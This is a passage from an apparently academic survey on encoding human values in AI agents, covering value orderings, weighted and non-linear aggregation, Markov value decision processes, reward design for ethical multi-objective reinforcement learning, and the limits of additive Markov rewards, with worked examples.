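Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, also have agents choose by an ordering of values. For each value, they label every change of state as promoting it, demoting it or leaving it unaffected. When several values are at stake, they compare only the most preferred. They accept that degrees of promotion might be desirable, but leave them out because researchers have not agreed on how to include them.

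Bench-Capon and Modgil's main example combines Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper with the parable of the prodigal son. The grasshopper has played all summer and asks the ant for food in winter. An ant that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life refuses. The father in the parable, who faces the same choice, ranks mercy above justice and gives. Each ordering gives a short, intelligible reason for the decision, which a list of decimal weights does not. But an ant that always put mercy first would feed a grasshopper that played every summer. To prevent this, they suggest a norm that requires the ant to give the first time and forbids it to give again. The ordering of the two values cannot express this compromise by itself, and the state also needs an extra entry to record past violations.

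Serramia and colleagues defend priority orders by arguing that decision-makers usually have only qualitative information. They can say whether a norm promotes a value but find it hard to say how much, and converting their judgements into numbers can introduce errors and biases. In the paper's example, a country must choose rules for its airport border. One candidate norm lets everyone cross freely and promotes free movement. Six others require identity documents, security checks or customs forms, and promote safety. The free-crossing norm is incompatible with each of the six, and the country prefers free movement to safety.

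An earlier method by Serramia and colleagues gave safety a utility of 1 and free movement a utility of 2, then added up the utilities of the norms. It chose a passport rule, a security check and a customs form over free crossing, because the three safety norms total 3 and free crossing only 2. They regard this as a bias towards values that many norms happen to support, and their new method chooses free crossing instead.

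Whether the old result was a mistake depends on what the authority meant by ranking free movement over safety. It may have meant that no amount of safety could compensate for a loss of free movement, or that free crossing mattered more than one safety check but less than three. The ranking alone is compatible with both. The new method is also very sensitive to this ranking. If the authority ranks the two values equally, the method counts norms and chooses three safety norms, but if the authority prefers free movement even slightly, the method chooses none of them.

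When the options are finite, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order. To solve their problem by computer, Serramia and colleagues give each of the six safety norms a weight of 1 and the free-crossing norm a weight of 7, one more than the other six combined. They prove that maximising this sum gives the same result as the priority order. Similarly, the driver chooses the city route over the motorway whenever the weight on efficiency is more than 8/3 times the weight on sustainability. To set such a weight, the designer has to know in advance how much there is to gain on the other value, as with a penalty for lying.

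When both scores can vary continuously, no function can represent a strict priority order. For every possible journey time, the function would have to leave a gap between its outputs for the most and least wasteful routes that take that long. These gaps could not overlap, because a faster route always ranks higher. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible journey times than fractions. The driver's ranking is a weak order, so it meets Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' definition of a value system, but it has no value system function.

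### A balanced option that no weights select

Suppose a town council scores three plans for a street on access and quiet. A through road scores (10, 0), a pedestrian zone (0, 10) and a street with slow traffic (4, 4). Many residents might prefer the slow street because it is the only plan that provides some of both. It is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan does better on one value without doing worse on the other.

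No choice of weights gives the slow street the highest weighted sum. Let the weight on access be w and the weight on quiet be 1 − w. The through road scores 10w, the pedestrian zone scores 10(1 − w), and the slow street always scores 4. At least one of the weights must be 0.5 or more, so the through road or the pedestrian zone scores at least 5.

On a graph of access against quiet, the slow street lies below the straight line joining the two extreme plans. That line passes through (5, 5). If the slow street had scored (6, 6), it would have been above the line, and it would have ranked first for any weight on access between 0.4 and 0.6.

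A defender of weighted sums could reply that the council should toss a coin between the through road and the pedestrian zone, since the average result is (5, 5), which beats the slow street on both values. But the town would still get only one of the two, and a resident who finds a street without any quiet unacceptable has no reason to be satisfied by the average.

Strict priority does no better here, because putting access first selects the through road and putting quiet first selects the pedestrian zone. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that weighted sums are simple but may not capture the intended behaviour, so researchers often use non-linear functions instead. It describes two such functions that researchers have used to treat several people fairly, and the same formulas can combine several values. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores and gives the largest weight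 to the lowest. Nash social welfare takes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product.

| Function | Through road | Slow street | Pedestrian zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Generalised Gini (0.7 × lower score + 0.3 × higher score) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nash social welfare | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Nash social welfare also avoids the problem with units. Doubling every access score multiplies every result by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking now depends on where the zero points are set. The route scores are negative, so a constant must be added to them before the geometric mean makes sense. Adding 3 to every score makes the motorway win, with a product of 1.62 against 1.2. Adding 2.2 to the efficiency scores and 3 to the sustainability scores instead makes the city route win, with 0.4 against 0.18.

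Weighted sums also fail here only if the scores are fixed. If the council replaced every score with its square root, the ranking of the plans under each value would stay the same, but the slow street would score (2, 2) and the extremes about (3.2, 0) and (0, 3.2). Equal weights would then select the slow street. So when the grounding consists only of rankings, whether a weighted sum can favour a compromise depends on the numbers the learner assigns. When the scores are measurements such as hours or litres, the learner cannot rescale them this way unless it also learns how alignment varies with them.

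Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum cannot represent more complex preferences. They suggest using a neural network as the aggregation function, but this would make the result much harder to interpret, so they also propose weights that change with context. Changing the weights would not help the council, since no weights select the slow street. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, when the right utility function is difficult to specify, a system can instead find several good policies and let the stakeholders choose. The council would then see all three plans without a single ranking.

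### Options a person cannot compare

A value system must be complete, so a person who cannot compare two options has no value system in this sense, no matter how definite her other preferences are.

Such a case behaves differently from a tie. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a job abroad and a move to be near her elderly father. If the two were equally good, an extra €500 a year would make the job the better choice. But she may well prefer the job with the extra money to the job without it and still be unable to decide between the better-paid job and the move. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It suggests that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

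The usual format for preference data cannot record this answer. In the comparisons that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use for groups, an agent can prefer the first option (1), prefer the second (0) or be indifferent (0.5). If the woman answers 0.5 when comparing the move with the job and again when comparing it with the better-paid job, a value system function must give all three options the same score. But she strictly prefers the better-paid job to the original one, so no function can fit all of her answers. A learner would treat at least one of them as an error. She could avoid the contradiction by skipping the comparisons she finds impossible, but the learned function would still rank those options.

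The natural alternative is a partial order, which keeps transitivity but drops completeness. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) let an authority rank its values this way. Two values are incomparable if the authority cannot tell which it prefers or whether it likes them equally. To choose a set of norms, the method converts the partial order into numbers. Each value's utility is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values immediately below it, so which of two incomparable values gets the higher utility depends on chance.

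The method can favour one value over another even when the authority cannot compare them. Suppose the authority ranks privacy above both comfort and speed, but cannot compare any of the three with safety. The utility of privacy is then the sum of three random numbers, while the utility of safety is just one. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, privacy gets the higher utility 23 times in 24, because two other values rank below it.

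The usual objection to partial orders is that an agent must choose anyway. A car at a junction has to take one road even if time and fuel are hard to compare. Serramia and colleagues switched to complete rankings of values in their 2020 paper because a complete ranking gives a preference between any two elements. The need to choose is a good reason to give an agent a rule that always produces a decision, but it does not show that the person whose values the agent serves has a complete ranking, since someone can pick one of two options without thinking it better.

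One can also compute with an incomplete value system. Suppose the driver commits only to efficiency counting for between one and four times as much as sustainability. One route is better than another if it scores higher at every ratio in that range. The city route and the motorway are then incomparable, because the motorway scores higher at ratios below about 2.7 and the city route scores higher at ratios above that. If the motorway's sustainability score rose slightly, from −1.20 to −1.19, the threshold would move only to exactly 2.7, and the routes would remain incomparable. The range therefore reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which no single set of weights can do.

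The stronger argument for completeness concerns repeated choices. Suppose the woman has the better-paid job abroad. She gives it up to live near her father, then gives that up for the original job. Each exchange is reasonable, since neither option is better than the other, but she ends up with €500 a year less than she started with. An agent with a complete ranking would not do this. An agent with a partial order could also avoid it by refusing anything worse than an option it had already given up, but it would need a memory of those options in addition to its preferences.

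A designer can always extend a partial order to a complete ranking that respects every preference the person has, but there are usually many such rankings. Some put the job first and others put her father first, and her preferences don't determine which one the agent should use.

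## From single situations to courses of action

A driver chooses between whole routes, but she also makes a choice at every junction, so a car that drives for her must be able to evaluate single turns as well as whole routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start by treating trajectories as the entities. An alignment function gives every trajectory a number for each value, and a value system ranks the trajectories.

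In their version of the car trip, each stretch of road between two intersections is a state. The actions are the stretches the driver can turn onto next. Each stretch has an average travel time and average fuel consumption, and a given turn always leads to the same stretch.

### Three assumptions

Scoring every trajectory separately is rarely practical. A journey past twenty junctions with three exits each has about 3.5 billion possible trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore make three assumptions:

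- Additive alignment: the alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of a reward over the trajectory's state-action pairs.
- Weighted values: an agent's value system over trajectories can be represented by a weighted sum of their alignments with each value, with no negative weights.
- Value-guided choice: rational artificial agents that choose trajectories mainly by their value systems can reproduce people's value-based decisions. Other considerations matter only when trajectories tie.

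Additive alignment is natural for the car trip, because adding up the time and fuel used on each stretch gives the totals for the journey. For other values, the assumption of additivity needs justification, and a later section discusses cases where it fails.

The assumption about choice concerns only what people choose, not how they think, but it still excludes many cases. Under this assumption, a driver who takes the city route out of habit, or because she misread a sign, would look like someone who cares about saving time.

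### The Markov value decision process

With these assumptions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a Markov value decision process as a tuple (S, A, T, V, R_V):

- S is a set of states and A a set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s.
- V = {v1, ..., vm} is a finite set of value labels.
- R_V = (R_v1, ..., R_vm) is a vector of value rewards. Each R_v(s, a) is a number for how far action a in state s is aligned with the value v.

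Formally, this is a multi-objective Markov decision process whose objectives are named after values. The value rewards determine a grounding, because adding up R_v along a trajectory gives the trajectory's alignment with v. For a one-step trajectory, the reward equals the alignment, so a value reward is an alignment function for single state-action pairs.

The tuple defines what the values mean in a domain but contains no weights for how much each one matters, so many agents with different priorities can share one process. Its returns are vectors, so ranking all policies also requires an agent's value system.

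### From a value system to a single reward

Take an agent j with aggregation function f and weights w1, ..., wm, and a trajectory τ made up of the state-action pairs (s_0, a_0), ..., (s_n, a_n). By definition, the agent's value system function applies f to the trajectory's alignment scores:

A_f(τ) = f(A_v1(τ), ..., A_vm(τ))

Additive alignment replaces each score with a sum over the steps t:

A_f(τ) = f(Σ_t R_v1(s_t, a_t), ..., Σ_t R_vm(s_t, a_t))

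Because f is a weighted sum, this equals:

A_f(τ) = Σ_i w_i × [Σ_t R_vi(s_t, a_t)]

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter:

A_f(τ) = Σ_t [Σ_i w_i × R_vi(s_t, a_t)]

The expression in brackets depends only on the state and action at one step. Calling it R_j(s, a) gives:

A_f(τ) = Σ_t R_j(s_t, a_t)

The agent's whole value system has become one ordinary reward, which any standard reinforcement learning method can maximise. Exchanging the sums requires f to be linear. If f were the square root of a product, for example, applying it to the totals would generally give a different result from applying it at each step and adding the results.

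The car trip is a numerical example of this. Suppose each route has three stretches whose rewards add up to the scores given earlier, and the driver again gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability.

| Stretch | Efficiency | Sustainability | Combined reward (2x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, first | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| City, second | −0.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| City, third | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
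| City route, total | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Access road | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Motorway | −1.3 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Exit road | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Motorway route, total | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Combining the values at each stretch and then adding the results gives −5.6 and −5.4, the same as combining the route totals. The motorway has the worst combined reward of any stretch but is part of the better route. An agent that only avoided the worst next step would miss the better route, so it still has to plan ahead.

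The derivation also works with discounting, but only if all the values have the same discount factor, so that γ^t multiplies every value's reward at step t. If the driver discounted future fuel use less steeply than future delays, no fixed reward with a single discount factor would generally represent those preferences.

When actions have uncertain results, an agent cannot pick a trajectory directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have it choose a policy that maximises the expected total of R_j, in practice up to some maximum number of steps. This expected total depends on more than the ranking of trajectories, so two equivalent value system functions can favour different gambles, as with the coin tosses described earlier. The problem does not arise in the road network, where every turn has a predictable result.

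### Two learning tasks

The process so far assumes that somebody knows the rewards and the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want a machine to learn both, and divide the work into two tasks:

- Value grounding learning: for each value v, learn the reward R_v from information about how well whole trajectories are aligned with v.
- Value system identification: given the value rewards and trajectories that an agent j has chosen, learn j's reward R_j by finding the function that aggregates the value rewards.

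For the car trip, experts would tell the learner which of two journeys is more sustainable, and the learner would have to infer what each stretch contributes. It would then watch a particular driver and estimate her weights. Throughout, it learns rewards for single steps from evidence about whole trajectories.

A designer can also separate the tasks completely, for instance by taking the grounding from questionnaires and learning only the weights from behaviour. The learner does not have to recover the exact function behind a driver's choices, because any equivalent function counts as a solution. This makes the task easier but leaves some doubt about what the learned weights mean.

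### Sums, averages and discounts

A plain sum is only one way to score a trajectory. Sierra and colleagues use the average over the steps, and reinforcement learning usually uses a discounted sum. The choice can reverse a ranking when trajectories differ in length. Suppose one trajectory earns a reward of 1 at each of three steps, and another earns 0.8 at each of five. The second has the higher sum (4 versus 3) but the lower average (0.8 versus 1).

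| Scoring rule | 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 4 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| Average | 1 | 0.8 |

The longer trajectory has the higher total reward, and it still ranks first with a discount factor of 0.9. The shorter one has the higher average reward, and it ranks first with a discount factor of 0.5 because the fourth and fifth steps are then worth too little to make up for the longer trajectory's lower reward at the start. The ranking switches at a discount factor of about 0.68.

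Whether to sum or average the rewards depends on what the steps represent. If each step is a meal delivered to someone who needs it, five fairly good meals are probably better than three excellent ones, and the sum reflects this. If each step is a minute of a bus ride and the reward measures how smooth it is, a passenger who wants a smooth ride has no reason to prefer a longer one, so the average makes more sense.

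No reward on single steps can reproduce the average's ranking when summed. The average ranks one step at 1 equal to three steps at 1, and a sum can do this only if each such step has a reward of 0. By the same argument, a step at 0.8 must also have a reward of 0. The sum would then rank a step at 1 equal to a step at 0.8, while the average ranks the step at 1 higher. Anyone who thinks the average is the correct measure of a value must therefore reject additive alignment for that value.

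The average has a serious drawback for the car trip, because it depends on how the map divides each route. The city route takes 1.8 hours over three stretches, an average of −0.6, and the motorway route takes 2.1 hours over three stretches, an average of −0.7. Suppose a mapmaker divides the motorway into four shorter stretches at its junctions. The route now has six stretches and an average of −0.35, so it appears more efficient than the city route, even though the journey is the same and the sum is still −2.1.

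The sum has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to the zero point of the rewards. Adding a constant to the score of every whole route does not change their ranking, but adding a positive constant to the reward of every step favours longer trajectories. In the example above, subtracting 1 from each reward turns the trajectories into 0, 0, 0 and five steps at −0.2, with sums of 0 and −1, so the shorter one now wins. If a designer added 1 to the efficiency reward of every stretch to avoid negative numbers, the car would gain reward by driving in circles. A model that adds up rewards therefore needs a meaningful zero for each step, such as no time spent or no fuel burned.

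Discounting also makes the order of events matter. A litre of fuel burned at the end of a trip counts for less than a litre burned at the start. This is hard to justify for fuel, but discounting is useful in practice because it keeps totals finite when a task has no definite end.

### Protocols as policies

In their 2025 work on firefighters, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also use discounting to connect the account of values as preferences between states to multi-objective reinforcement learning. They consider an organisation that wants a set of instructions for its members, called a protocol, that respects several values. They define a protocol as a function that gives each action in each state a number from 0 to 1. An action with 0 is forbidden, an action with 1 is obligatory, and an action with a number in between is permitted and recommended to that degree. The number can also serve as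 the probability that someone following the protocol takes the action, so a protocol has the same form as a policy.

To score a path p with respect to a value, they replace the average of Sierra and colleagues with a normalised discounted sum:

align_γ(p) = (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × align(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Each transition has an alignment between −1 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total in that range. A protocol's alignment is the expected score of the paths that start from a given state when people follow the protocol.

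They then assume that the world is Markovian, which is true of every deterministic world. Under this assumption, they build a multi-objective Markov decision process with the same states and actions, using each value's alignment function as a reward. They prove that, for any discount factor below 1, a protocol is Pareto-optimal in the original world exactly when it is a Pareto-optimal policy in this process.

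The proof is short. A policy's value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards, so a protocol's alignment is that expected sum multiplied by 1 − γ. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant does not change which protocol does better on each value. The theorem lets an organisation use existing algorithms to find good protocols, but it depends mostly on the new definition of path alignment and does not show that the original average fits the framework.

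The normalised discounted sum and the average can disagree even when γ is close to 1. For paths that continue forever, the normalised discounted sum approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1, if that average exists. For paths that end, the formula in effect counts all later steps as zeros. With γ = 0.9, the path 1, 1, 1 scores 0.27 and the five steps at 0.8 score 0.33, whereas the average ranks the first path higher. As γ moves closer to 1, the comparison between these two paths gets closer to a comparison of their plain sums.

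### The firefighter example

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate their method with a burning building and two values. Professionalism means following the fire department's rules and principles, which include protecting its own staff. Proximity means understanding the community and how the incident affects it, which favours fast rescues. A state records the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, the visibility and the firefighter's health, for a total of 400 states. There are five actions:

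| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 |
| Coordinate with other agencies | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.6 (0.3 if equipment is not ready) | 0.5 |
| Evacuate one occupant | Lower with a stronger fire or poor visibility | 1 |

Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building, score −1 on both values. So does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated.

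One protocol requires the firefighter to assess the situation, then put out the fire, then evacuate the occupants. The resulting path has eight steps: one assessment, three rounds of containment and four rescues. With γ = 0.7, the protocol scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity.

The plain average of the same eight steps would be about 0.88 for professionalism and 0.51 for proximity. Proximity falls so far under discounting because the rescues come last. A reward is multiplied by 0.24 at the fifth step and by 0.17 at the sixth, so the 0.5 lost in the initial assessment outweighs the first two rescues together. Whether this describes the protocol fairly depends on how urgent the rescues are, so the discount factor is partly an ethical choice here.

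With the same discount factor, the researchers' algorithm took four iterations to find 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for a moderate fire with four people inside, poor visibility and unprepared equipment. Instead of choosing weights for the two values, the researchers propose that decision-makers look at the scores of all 50 and select one. A second algorithm then recovers the actions that protocol prescribes. The protocol with the highest proximity score (0.74), for example, scores 0.48 for professionalism and begins by evacuating an occupant.

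In the simulation, evacuating someone in those conditions injures the firefighter. The injury does not directly lower either alignment score, because only incapacity has its own penalty. A decision-maker who chose a protocol strictly by its two scores, as the researchers suggest, would not see the injury. Checking the recovered actions before adopting a protocol would help catch it.

### Agents with goals of their own

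The firefighters' protocol has no purpose apart from the two values. Most artificial agents also have a task, such as delivering a parcel, and will neglect a value if doing so earns more reward. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues addressed this by designing the agent's rewards so that aligned behaviour also earns the agent the most reward.

Their agent has an individual reward R_0 for its task as well as the ethical reward described earlier, which combines penalties for violating norms with bonuses for praiseworthy actions. An ethical policy is "ethical-optimal" if no other ethical policy does better on the agent's own task. The designer gives the agent this combined reward:

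R_0 + w_e × (ethical reward)

The designer needs an ethical weight w_e large enough that every policy that maximises the combined reward is ethical-optimal, but otherwise as small as possible, so that the new environment stays close to the original.

Such a weight exists if the process is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by considering deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. A finite process has only finitely many of them. Each unethical one has a lower ethical total than an ethical policy in some state, so a sufficiently large weight makes that shortfall outweigh anything the policy gains on the task. The designer can therefore take the largest weight that any unethical policy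 requires, which might not exist if there were infinitely many policies to rule out.

To find the smallest suitable weight, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, which here means the policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights. It then picks the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical totals and solves for the weight at which the first overtakes the second.

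Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues apply this to the civility example, in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. The ethical rewards are the same as before. Three policies make up the convex hull:

| Policy | Individual total | Ethical total | Best when w_e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
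| Regimented: obeys the norm against hitting | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from the inequality 0.59 + 0.24w_e > 1.43 + 0.12w_e, which holds when w_e is greater than 7. The researchers suggest a weight of 7.1.

At that weight, the ethical policy totals 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282. An agent that learned slightly imperfectly could therefore settle on the regimented policy and lose only 0.012. The unethical policy totals only 1.12, so a small learning error is much more likely to make the agent neglect the bin than break the ban on hitting. A designer who wants a safer margin can choose a larger weight, but this changes the agent's rewards more.

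The ethical totals are also discounted, by a factor of 0.7 per step, so a reward of 1 received four steps in the future is worth 0.24. Oddly, an agent that reached the bin one step later would not count as ethical, because its score of about 0.17 would fall short of the most praise it could have accumulated.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had earlier tested the same game with ethical rewards ten times larger, so the threshold was 0.7 instead of 7. They set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent for 5,000 iterations with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from trial and error how much each action is worth in each state. The agent's totals settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for ethics, which are the ethical policy's totals with those larger rewards. The 2022 article repeats the weight of 0.71 in its account of training, but with its smaller rewards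 that weight would make the unethical policy optimal. Reproducing the experiment with the smaller rewards requires a weight above 7, such as 7.1.

### Extending the method to several values

An agent may have to respect several values that conflict with each other and with its task. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) start from a strict priority order over the values. They include the agent's task in this order as the value of "achievement", one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. They do not allow achievement to come first, because they hold that the end does not justify the means.

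An ethical policy is now one that is best according to the priority order. In any finite process, some set of strictly positive weights provably makes only ethical policies optimal. Such weights exist because they only have to separate finitely many deterministic policies.

Their proof begins with two values. For each policy that falls short on the more important value, they divide its gain on the less important value by its loss on the more important one. If the weight on the more important value exceeds the largest of these ratios, every such trade lowers the weighted sum. To add a third value, they treat the weighted sum of the first two as a single value and repeat the argument.

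A small example has one state and four actions, with rewards of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third value matters most, then the first, then the second. The third action is best because it ties with the second action on the most important value and beats it on the next. Weights of (10, 1, 100) select the third action, giving the four actions totals of −46, 808, 843 and 253. The much smaller weights (3, 1, 4) also select it, with totals of 15, 33, 47 and 26. Equal weights would select it too, even though they would violate the priority order by ranking the fourth action above the second. The weights only have to put the right policy first, not reproduce the entire priority order.

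The main experiment is a simulated car that must reach its destination on a small grid. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. The car earns 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 in comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Pedestrians choose at random where to cross, so the car cannot predict their movements exactly.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found 14 policies on the relevant part of the convex hull. Under the ethical policy, the car scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety, because it reaches its destination without crossing a bump or hitting anyone. A policy that maximized only achievement would score 10 on that value, but −20 and −7.5 on the other two. The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the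 ethical policy.

Both ethical values take priority over achievement despite having smaller weights. Each violation carries a penalty of 10 before weighting, so a modest weight is enough for the penalty to outweigh any gain. In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver's weights describe how she trades one value against another. The car's weights are instead chosen to produce the desired behaviour, so they do not show which value matters most.

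The algorithm chooses weights by minimising the total weighted reward of the ethical policy, on the assumption that the designer has reason to keep rewards small. In the car example this criterion does not favour any particular weights, because the weight on achievement is fixed at 1 and the ethical policy scores 0 on the other two values. Its total is 6 whatever weights those two values have. Larger penalties for collisions and bumps would not change this total and would leave a wider margin for error.

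Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) present the method as a journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, and report that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. In the 2023 version, the convex hull already contains the best policy for every priority order, so when the order changes, the algorithm only has to pick a different policy from the hull and recalculate the weights.

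### What the guarantee costs

Computing the convex hull takes nearly all of the running time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how long it takes in an artificial grid world with between two and nine values and between two and nine cells along each dimension, running each of the 64 combinations ten times. Half of the combinations took at most 10 seconds, but 13 took more than 10 hours. With seven cells per dimension, the average time rose from about 6 seconds for four values to 49 seconds for five, 696 for six and 17,272 (nearly five hours) for seven.

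Part of this growth comes from the larger number of states. Each new value adds a dimension to the grid, so going from four values to seven raises the number of states 343-fold, from 2,401 to 823,543. The time per state increases about ninefold. A problem with many values but few states could therefore be much easier than these times suggest.

To compute the convex hull with this algorithm, the designer also needs to have a model of the states, the transitions and the agent's individual reward in advance. The ethical weight she needs depends on that reward. If the agent's reward for getting to work in the civility game were ten times as large, the ethical weight would have to exceed 70 instead of 7. With a weight of 7.1, the agent would still throw the rubbish aside.

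By the time the algorithm has found the weights, it has also found the ethical policy, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy and skip the training. Designing rewards is more useful when she controls the environment but not the agent, for instance when a platform sets incentives for software that other companies have written. But she is then less likely to know the agent's individual reward.

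Finally, the guarantee applies to optimal policies, not to an agent that is still learning. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that their agent can still behave unethically and receives a penalty when it does. A Q-learning agent has to hit someone to learn that doing so is penalized, which is acceptable in a simulated street but not in a real one.

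## What additive rewards and fixed weights cannot express

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turn a value system into a single reward by assuming that alignment adds up over steps and that an agent's weights stay fixed. Both assumptions suit fuel and travel time. The first is less plausible for fairness, where the merit of an action often depends on what came before, and the second is less plausible for a driver whose priorities change when she enters a crowded district.

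### Values that depend on history

Suppose a household robot decides who washes up on Monday and Tuesday, and the two flatmates, Ana and Ben, want to take turns. The states are the two days and the actions are the two names. Let a1 and b1 be the rewards for choosing Ana and Ben on Monday, and a2 and b2 the rewards for choosing them on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Total reward | Do they take turns? |
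|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | a1 + b2 | Yes |
| Ben | Ana | b1 + a2 | Yes |
| Ana | Ana | a1 + a2 | No |
| Ben | Ben | b1 + b2 | No |

The two fair rotas have a combined total of a1 + b1 + a2 + b2, and so do the two unfair ones, so the fair rotas cannot both score higher than both unfair ones. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies a2 and b2 by the same factor. A reward on single state-action pairs can get at most two of the four comparisons between a fair and an unfair rota right, so a learner restricted to such rewards would do no better than guessing.

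Promises raise the same difficulty. Suppose the robot can promise on Monday to lend a neighbour the household's ladder on Tuesday. Lending the ladder is better than keeping it at home if the robot promised, and worse if it did not. If Tuesday's state contains only the day, lending would need both a higher and a lower reward than keeping the ladder at home.

The usual fix is to add memory to the state. Tuesday becomes two states, "Tuesday after Ana" and "Tuesday after Ben", and in each the robot earns a reward of 1 for choosing the other person. For the promise, the state needs an extra entry that records whether one is outstanding.

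The number of extra states depends on how much history the value requires. If the flatmates only mind washing up twice in a row, the robot just has to remember who washed up last. If they want equal numbers of turns over 30 days, it needs a tally, which can take 30 different values by the last day. A complete record of who washed up each day would have 2^29 possible values by then, or about 537 million. Tracking whether each of ten promises is outstanding multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

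*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory for problems with a fixed number of periods. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent whenever the same next step is added to both. For example, if only the tally matters, the robot can use one memory state for "Ana, Ben" and "Ben, Ana", but needs a different one for "Ana, Ana".

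This construction starts from known preferences, which must be complete, transitive and consistent over time. A value learner still has to infer the preferences, so its designer has to guess what the agent should remember. If the designer leaves out the tally of turns, the learner cannot represent a preference for dividing turns equally, however many comparisons it is trained on.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

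*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with the same structure as the washing-up rota to prove a more general limit. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, it proves that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

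The theorem assumes a finite environment whose states the designer cannot change, deterministic policies, and deterministic rewards. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if, from the starting state, those policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower value. The result affects values about how actions relate to each other, such as consistency. For example, no Markov reward on a grid makes "always move in the same direction" better than everything else without also specifying which direction.

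In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) give a stronger version of the theorem, which says that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. This is false for the smallest environments. With one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or make them tie, which covers every possible set.

When the environment is known, a linear program can determine whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for every state and action, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist, and Abel and colleagues prove that it can do so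 in polynomial time.

They also ran this check on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially constructed cases, although random sets are not a sample of human values.

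Some tasks could be expressed with a Markov reward if the acceptable options did not have to tie. Suppose every rota is acceptable except the one in which Ben washes up twice. No Markov reward gives the three acceptable rotas equal totals and the unacceptable one a lower total. A reward of 1 each time Ana washes up ranks all three above it, with totals of 2, 1 and 1 against 0, but a robot that maximised this reward would always choose Ana.

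Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. This is a problem for value learning because a designer usually wants a learned grounding to work in environments that were not in the data.

### The axioms behind an additive reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions under which preferences reduce to a reward. They start from preferences between lotteries, each of which gives various finite histories with certain probabilities. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and must meet three further conditions:

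- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery between A and C is at least as good as one between B and C with the same probabilities.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
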